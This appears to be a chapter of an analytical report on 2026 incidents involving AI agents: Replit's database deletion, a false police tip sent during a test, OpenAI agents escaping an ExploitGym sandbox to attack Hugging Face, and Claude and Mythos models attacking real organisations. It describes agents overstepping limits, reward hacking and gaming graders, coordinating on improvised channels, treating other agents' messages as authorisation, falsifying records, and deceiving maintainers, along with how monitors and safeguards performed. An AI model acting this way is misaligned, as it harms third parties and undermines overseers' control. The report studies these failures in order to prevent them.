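An agent that is building an app can usually work on a copy of the database. If Replit's agent had been able to write only to a copy, it could not have deleted Lemkin's live contacts, whether or not it obeyed the code freeze. Replit has since made this separation automatic. A platform could also enforce a code freeze through permissions, with a switch that makes the database read-only until the user turns it off. The agent needs access to the live system only when finished changes go into it.

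The police had no permission to narrow, since anyone could use their form. But Anthropic controlled the software through which the model reached the web. Browsers submit most forms with a different kind of request from the one that loads a page, so that software could have let the model read pages while blocking most submissions. This would have prevented the model from practising on live forms, which may have been part of the test's purpose. Saved copies of web pages largely solve that problem, because the model can fill in the forms without anything reaching the police. Anthropic has now moved some of its tests on public websites offline.

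### Approval before an irreversible act

Lemkin had already told the agent to show him every proposed change for approval, but he relied on the agent to stop and ask. Approval is reliable only if conventional software holds the command until the user clicks to approve it. The user should also see the command itself rather than the agent's description of it, since an agent that fabricates test results may also misdescribe a deletion.

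As with CaMeL's policies, too many approval requests would lead users to approve everything, so it makes sense to require approval only for acts that are hard to undo. Software often can't recognise those acts from the wording of a command alone. For example, deleting a table is routine during development but forbidden during a freeze. Zhang and Jiang argue that a check must take into account which resources belong to the owner, whom the owner trusts, and what the owner has authorised. Their system stopped 64 per cent of asset destruction and 70 per cent of unauthorised autonomy in a set of test scenarios. Those figures probably overstate its performance, because Zhang wrote and labelled the scenarios after tuning the system.

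Anyone asked to approve the made-up homicide tip in Philadelphia would surely have refused, but the automated test was working through pages unsupervised late in the evening. It could have held each form for someone to review the next day, though this would have taken staff time. To reduce that work, the software would have to distinguish a police form from a newsletter sign-up, even though both end in a submit button.

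### Backups and retractions

A backup limits the damage when every other defence has failed, and it saved Lemkin's data, though Replit's rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, and users need to learn about recovery from a source other than the agent. Vanlightly, an engineer who discusses the case on his blog, describes another incident a few days later, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Casual users like this are probably the least likely to have a backup.

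Restoring a backup can't undo a sent message. The police can delete the false tip, but if a detective had spent a week on it, they couldn't recover that time. The nearest equivalent to a backup is a prompt retraction, which depends on somebody noticing the message. If Anthropic had checked its logs every morning, it could have told the police on 19 July, before the tip was likely to have done much harm. Instead, the company took 72 days to find the tip and at least nine more to report it. During that time, only the spam marking kept the tip from investigators.

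### More precise instructions

Lemkin gave clear instructions and repeated them, so better wording would probably not have saved his database. An instruction is text in the model's context window. It makes some outputs less likely but does not prevent any of them. Irregular reached a similar view of its own agents and warned that telling an agent to be creative but not malicious is not a reliable solution.

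The Philadelphia instructions, by contrast, didn't explicitly ban submitting forms. The model apparently followed the rules it had. It didn't log in or buy anything, and the ban on entering personal data may be why it left the name and contact fields blank. An explicit ban might therefore have worked, although in another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

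The ban on submitting anything "destructive" was little help, because a false tip doesn't destroy anything in the ordinary sense. Anyone writing a list of bans has to anticipate every threat, which is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder described. A list of permitted actions is easier to get right. If the test had allowed the model only to read pages and follow links, the police form would have been off limits even if nobody had thought of it. Software can also enforce most of such a list, but not a word like "destructive".

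## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack, and no outsider had manipulated them. To Hugging Face, however, the attack looked like the work of a skilled intruder with exposed credentials and knowledge of unpublished software flaws, so analyzing the case requires both threat models.

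### A test that reached the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Researchers at four institutions built it from 898 real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Each task gives an agent a reported vulnerability to turn into a working attack on a target program. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a flag, a piece of data it is supposed to get only by breaking into the target. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model solved 157 tasks.

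OpenAI wanted to measure the full ability of its models, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It relied on sandboxes to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what happened next and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

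- On 8 July, agents reached the public internet by exploiting flaws in the package service. They also began using the service as a message board, where they left notes for one another.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and posted them on the board.
- On 11 July, agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then began running their own commands there.
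- By early on 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
- On 13 July, they copied private source code, and Hugging Face shut them out.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July, a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and stop the test. The next day it linked the attack to its own agents, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

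The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a limited amount of other private data. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck. While investigating the alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents reached the internet.

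OpenAI also let three outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### The same attack from two sides

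Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an attacker sent the company a malicious dataset, took control of a server that processed it, collected credentials and moved to other systems. The logs held more than 17,000 events from many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face concluded that an AI system had run the attack from start to finish, but did not know which model it used. The company suggested either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open model without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), written before OpenAI came forward, called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

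Hugging Face was right about the AI system, but both of its suggestions wrongly implied that a person had aimed the system at the company, or at least released it without restrictions for that purpose. The mistake did little harm because Hugging Face's response did not depend on the intruder's identity. The company informed law enforcement, fixed the flaws, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and rebuilt the compromised servers. It would have needed the same repairs after an attack by a criminal gang. The repairs also had to be thorough because, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

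Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to switch to an open model on its own servers. For a test, OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters on the models that carried out the attack.

OpenAI's position was different, because it had authorised the test and given each agent a computer and a way to fetch packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs first left messages in the package service using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for legitimate use, so a security team looking for a compromised account would not have found one. Later, agents took access that nobody had granted, including administrator rights over the package service. On 19 July they gained control of a group of OpenAI's research servers, so in Zhang and Jiang's terms the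 agents harmed their owner as well as a stranger.

The five questions from the first section therefore have different answers depending on where an investigator stands.

| Question | At Hugging Face, on 16 July | At OpenAI, after its investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | An unknown AI system, presumably on someone's behalf | OpenAI's models |
| Whose access? | Exposed user credentials, then Hugging Face's own | Access granted for the test, then access the agents took |
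| Attacker? | Presumed | None |
| Record that could distinguish the case | Logs of the intrusion, which did not identify the model | The agents' messages and reasoning |
| What would end the danger? | Fixed flaws, new credentials and rebuilt servers | An end to the test, then withdrawal or retraining of the models |

As in the gym case, neither side's repairs were enough without the other's.

### What training had rewarded

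Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company says four patterns contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

Reward hacking appeared in training well before July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send test inputs to the original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Training then made similar behaviour more likely.

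Another task asked an agent to publish a post on a test website and make it show a particular time. The website had no setting for this, so the agent explored its surroundings, found that it could take full control of the machine, and changed the time from there. It was rewarded for that too, because the scoring in both cases considered only the result, which was correct. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that at this scale it is hard to ensure every problem has a proper solution.

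OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, to find out how common such behaviour had been. This text may not reflect everything that drives a model's actions. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that led to the attack, and out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one of them.

This is good evidence that training strengthened the habit, but weaker evidence that the habit explains the attack, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks without those rewards. The boundary between cheating and a legitimate shortcut is also hard to define. OpenAI points out that most of the cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and that people often want an agent to find a shortcut. For example, a programmer does well to look up a solution online, unless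 the task is meant to test whether they can solve the problem themselves.

### Tasks that may have had no solution

Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. To see how strong the link is, we can compare the chance that an unsolved task came up with the chance that one of the other 700 did:

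(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Most agents that could do their tasks had no reason to go there.

A better model might solve some of the tasks that no model has solved. But Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken with the intended vulnerability. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Both figures could still be right, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some of the "solved" tasks may have been impossible to solve in the intended way.

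OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task, and some could reason for far longer than its products allow. The agents that could reason longest were the most likely to join the message board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board. However, OpenAI also found that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked on a task.

The agents continued because they misunderstood how the grader worked. Their instructions told them to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's published paper also describes a check for whether the intended vulnerability was used. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents developed a universal cheat that gave them the correct flag for any task. They didn't think the flag would be enough, because they expected the grader to examine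 how they had got it.

OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Unlike the Philadelphia instructions, which had left out a ban on submitting forms, these instructions contained the relevant ban. The agents still didn't keep to the intended method, and the ban gave them a reason to look for ways to make another method appear legitimate.

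### The message board

The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official communication tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

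In July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were already established on the board when the attack began, and that more than 90 per cent of them quickly took part. This rate can't be generalised to all copies of the model, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the board, and those that did usually had impossible tasks.

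The board let agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the grader. On the board, agents that were nearly out of time could try risky experiments and pass on the results, and some accepted that this would probably make them fail their own task. One agent became a coordinator that sent out about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and others took over parts of its projects. Agents also developed rules for shared resources, using words such as HOLD and VETO.

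The agents were only loosely organised. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and acted on poor predictions. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, apparently to test ways of fooling the automated grader.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which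 an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

Instructions from other agents also led hesitant agents to proceed. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused because its user had not asked for that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

This resembles prompt injection, although no outsider was involved. In the notation of the first section, the message was part of c, the text that tools return, but the agent gave it the authority of I, the user's instruction. The agent that wrote "GO" had no more right to authorise an attack than the one that obeyed. Peters-Gill and colleagues' team of agents failed at the same trust boundary. The researchers' fix would be hard to apply here because it requires agents to communicate through a channel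 that the developer controls, and the agents in this attack had made their own channel.

### Stealing the answers or studying the grader

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models had attacked to get test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its technical report still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

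Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found an interest in the grader in 97 transcripts and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When it had to assign each agent one primary motive, it chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

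These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels closely and the two motives overlap. A record of an earlier attempt could contain a solution or show how the grader had treated that attempt. Still, their explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. The agents already knew how to get the flags, and many were convinced that no legitimate solution to their task existed, so a stolen answer key would have been of limited use to them. In its shorter account of 26 August, OpenAI comes close to this view, saying that beliefs about the grader led many agents to continue the attack long after they had the right flag.

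The difference matters for prevention. If agents are mainly looking for answers, a developer can keep answer keys where they can't reach them. If they are mainly trying to find out how the grader will judge them, hiding the answers will not help much. Removing impossible tasks, or giving credit to an agent that reports one and stops, would probably help more.

Several agents also had no precise plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later became one of the main coordinators, hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its task but was prepared to find nothing. It reasoned that its large remaining budget could "help broader ecosystem". An agent reasoning this way could see almost any new access as worth having.

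### What the investigators could not check

The outside investigation was unusually deep for six days' work. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the agents' unedited reasoning, answered their questions and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI nevertheless set the limits of the investigation. The agreed questions covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they left out the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own servers. They also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI's explanation that training rewarded cheating and probing therefore rests on its own analysis. The investigators couldn't question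 the research model because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this pressure influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

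The investigators had far too much material to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about and sometimes failed to make clear that an action had been malicious. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. The counts of participants are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

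### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

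On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route to administrator access and started a clean copy. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

In all three cases, somebody noticed the problem but misunderstood what it meant. A team looking for intruders may be reassured to learn that suspicious traffic comes from an authorised test, because that rules out an intruder. The same discovery should be worrying if the danger comes from the model's own decisions. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

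### Replaying the attack with safeguards

The evaluation ran without most of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI later tested what those safeguards might have done by applying them to saved transcripts or to new runs of the benchmark.

- With the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, the tendency of a model to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold.
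- A second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried.
- OpenAI's current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The 100-fold reduction would not necessarily reduce the harm by as much. Applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, it would leave seven. It took only one agent to find the exposed credentials and one to discover the first way into Hugging Face's servers. But seven agents would have had far less help from each other and might never have got that far. OpenAI also calls some of these experiments preliminary.

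Unlike a monitor that only raises an alarm, the review model can block an action or ask the user to approve it. In a test with thousands of agents, there may be no user available to ask, so the model would have to decide by itself whether to block. OpenAI does not report how often the model would have blocked legitimate actions.

OpenAI says that its ordinary filters against cyberattacks would have flagged the models' output as unsafe. But ExploitGym requires models to carry out attacks, so a filter that blocked them would have prevented the intrusion by making the test impossible to run. OpenAI needed a way to tell an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else.

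OpenAI dates the first disclosure of secrets by Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The monitor would have raised an alarm an estimated day or more before that, which is at least five hours before an agent found the 14 exposed credentials. If staff had stopped the test at once, the agents would not have obtained those credentials.

But the replay can't show that staff would have done so, and on 27 June they had decided against it. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

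The replay may also overstate how well the monitor would have worked without hindsight. For its review of past training, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, and its current system may include those improvements. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that covers every training run will check many harmless transcripts. Detection also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. These agents wrote explicitly about cheating, but a model that reasoned less openly would be harder to catch.

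### Revoked credentials and a withdrawn model

OpenAI's first clean-up, in early July, was close to what a company would do after an ordinary intrusion. It revoked credentials, removed the agents' means of gaining administrator access and erased their messages. The day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet, and within hours they had a new message board. The research model had been trained while agents could use the old board, so wiping the messages from the package service did not remove whatever the model had learned.

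After 20 July, OpenAI went much further. By 23 July, it had shut down all work that used the family of research models and locked away their weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that it had only just identified.

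Revoking a credential affects access to one set of systems, and the owner can issue a replacement in minutes, whereas withdrawing a model affects everything people use it for, and training a replacement may take months. In both cases it is difficult to find every copy, and a forgotten version of a model can keep running just as a forgotten token can keep working. Later models may also inherit the problem if developers trained them from the withdrawn model or on its output.

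Revoking credentials worked at Hugging Face, and on 13 July agents reported on the board that their access had stopped. But the attack had already lost most of its force by then, because at about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators classed as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a larger attack for another day.

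Withdrawing the research model did not remove every model that had taken part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part, remained on sale with the safeguards that the test had left out. Its agents had also run code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. OpenAI therefore needed to cancel the keys and change the model's behaviour.

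OpenAI also changed how it trains models. It is making wider use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials. These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but the company hasn't yet shown that they work under the conditions of July, with thousands of agents, days to work and unsolvable tasks.

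OpenAI has relied on conventional security for its research environment. It removed the package service, put stronger barriers between sandboxes and the rest of its network, and restricted internet access through several independent controls, so that a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. While making these changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

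## Claude models attack real organisations during tests, 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet during security tests that should have been sealed off. In July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models didn't need to exploit software flaws to get out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents had, because a configuration mistake had left their internet connection open.

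All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill. The organiser hides a piece of data, the flag, on a machine in a practice network, and the participant has to break in and retrieve it. The scenario is fictional, and participants may choose their own method.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says that Irregular, the firm that ran the simulated company described earlier, built the practice networks. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without their filters against cyberattacks.

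### Four tests with an open connection

Claude Mythos 5 decided to reach its flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and waiting for the fictional company to install it. To get an account, it tried to register email addresses, searched for a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it went online, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the vendor's live database.

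In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. The model attacked that company in four runs of the test. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

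The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It ran tests to see whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into a system unrelated to the exercise. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

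The earliest incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

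Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. Claude had attacked a real organisation in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often Claude attacks when it can, because it may never have reached the internet in most of the runs. The search also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the Opus 4.6 case only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

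The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. If the security vendor had noticed its intrusion, it would have seen an outsider using its scanner's genuine credentials, as in the Snowflake thefts. It could have ended the intrusion by replacing the credentials, but Anthropic had to explain why its model had used them.

### From operational failure to misalignment

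In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic pointed out that the models had been doing what the exercise asked, which was to attack something. Practice networks also often include realistic details, so looking real is not clear evidence that a target is real. The most recent of the three models had stopped when it realised where it was. Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour.

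In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models. By 9 September, it had named these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

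Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, which it took as a sign that the scenario was staged. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed each tool result the model had received to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent, but they cover only the period when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

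Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies judged each result in isolation, whereas the original model had been told that it had no internet access. Suppose that this statement justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated. A result ten times as likely on the real internet would reduce those odds to about 10 to 1, so the model would still be right to believe in the simulation. But three such independent results would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet, and Mythos 5 received far more than three results that its copies considered real. The prompt can therefore explain why the model initially believed it was in a simulation, but not why it continued to believe this for so long.

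Anthropic also paused the saved transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero by the time the package went online. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise).

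It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that the systems were real. Tools that translate its internal activity into words sometimes indicated that a system was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. These tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Restarting the transcripts

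Anthropic's most informative experiments did not depend on the models' accounts of themselves. It used a method called resampling:

1. Choose a point in the saved transcript, such as the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package.
2. Change the evidence at that point, for instance by adding a sign that a system is real. Keep an unchanged version for comparison.
3. Let the model continue from there many times, since its output varies. For longer continuations, another Claude model makes up the tools' replies, so nothing reaches the internet.
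4. Have a grading model count how often the harmful action occurs in each version.

The experimenters change the text that tools return (c in the notation of the first section) and keep the model (π) the same. If the model's actions change, the new evidence is the likely cause. If they don't, that evidence probably had little effect on the model's decision.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
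|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that a host was on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route |
| Internal research model | None, restarted where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Never stopped |
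| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning asserting that the systems were real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company 69% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against it 67% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted against it 23% of the time, mostly by reading |
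| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of samples in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement made it abandon its plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of samples.

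The internal research model's result undermines one of Anthropic's July arguments. The model's decision to stop had looked like a sign that newer models behave better, but when Anthropic restarted the transcript from the same point, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might have stopped later in the other runs, but Anthropic can't say how likely that was because it doesn't know whether a model that has ignored one opportunity to stop becomes less likely to take the next.

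Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It assumed it had permission because the exercise network could reach the company and the names matched. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no permission.

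Reminders also became less effective after the model took more turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when this message was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models it tested.

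These figures come from transcripts in which a model had already gone wrong or was about to, and automated graders did most of the counting. Differences between versions of a transcript are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic has not resampled the Opus 4.6 transcript. Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it usually described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Only about 1 per cent of its reasoning steps raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone else.

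### The case for an operational failure

Despite the new diagnosis, there is still good evidence that the people running the tests were largely responsible. None of the four attacks would have happened if the practice networks had been sealed. The prompts also contained a false statement about internet access and set no boundaries. The experiments with Opus 4.7 show that a clear boundary could have made a large difference.

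Two of the models also had tasks they could no longer complete. Anthropic restarted the internal research model's transcript and added an instruction saying it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times without being told it could, which makes it hard to call relentless, although it also attacked a stranger's machine.

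The models pursued only the flag. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or avoid oversight. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

These facts better explain how the models got online than what they did there. Anthropic noted in July that a person who had to hunt for money to buy a phone number would probably have begun to doubt that this was part of the exercise. The two explanations are also compatible. Sealing the test network protects outsiders from whatever a model decides, and better training adds protection when the network isn't fully sealed.

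### A British test with the internet switched on

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, it had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

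In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It had not concealed evidence in this way in Anthropic's test. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The Record noted that the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, by contrast, had attacked infrastructure and had not set out to deceive people.

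The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

This incident helps to test the operational explanation because the agents got online through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose so they could download tools, not through a misconfigured network. AISI did make other mistakes. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But the faulty prompts can't fully explain the attacks, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

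On 23 October, Anthropic published its assessment of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same day, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI published their own, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), for which they reran the challenge in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These findings support Anthropic's diagnosis with evidence from a second organisation and a different test.

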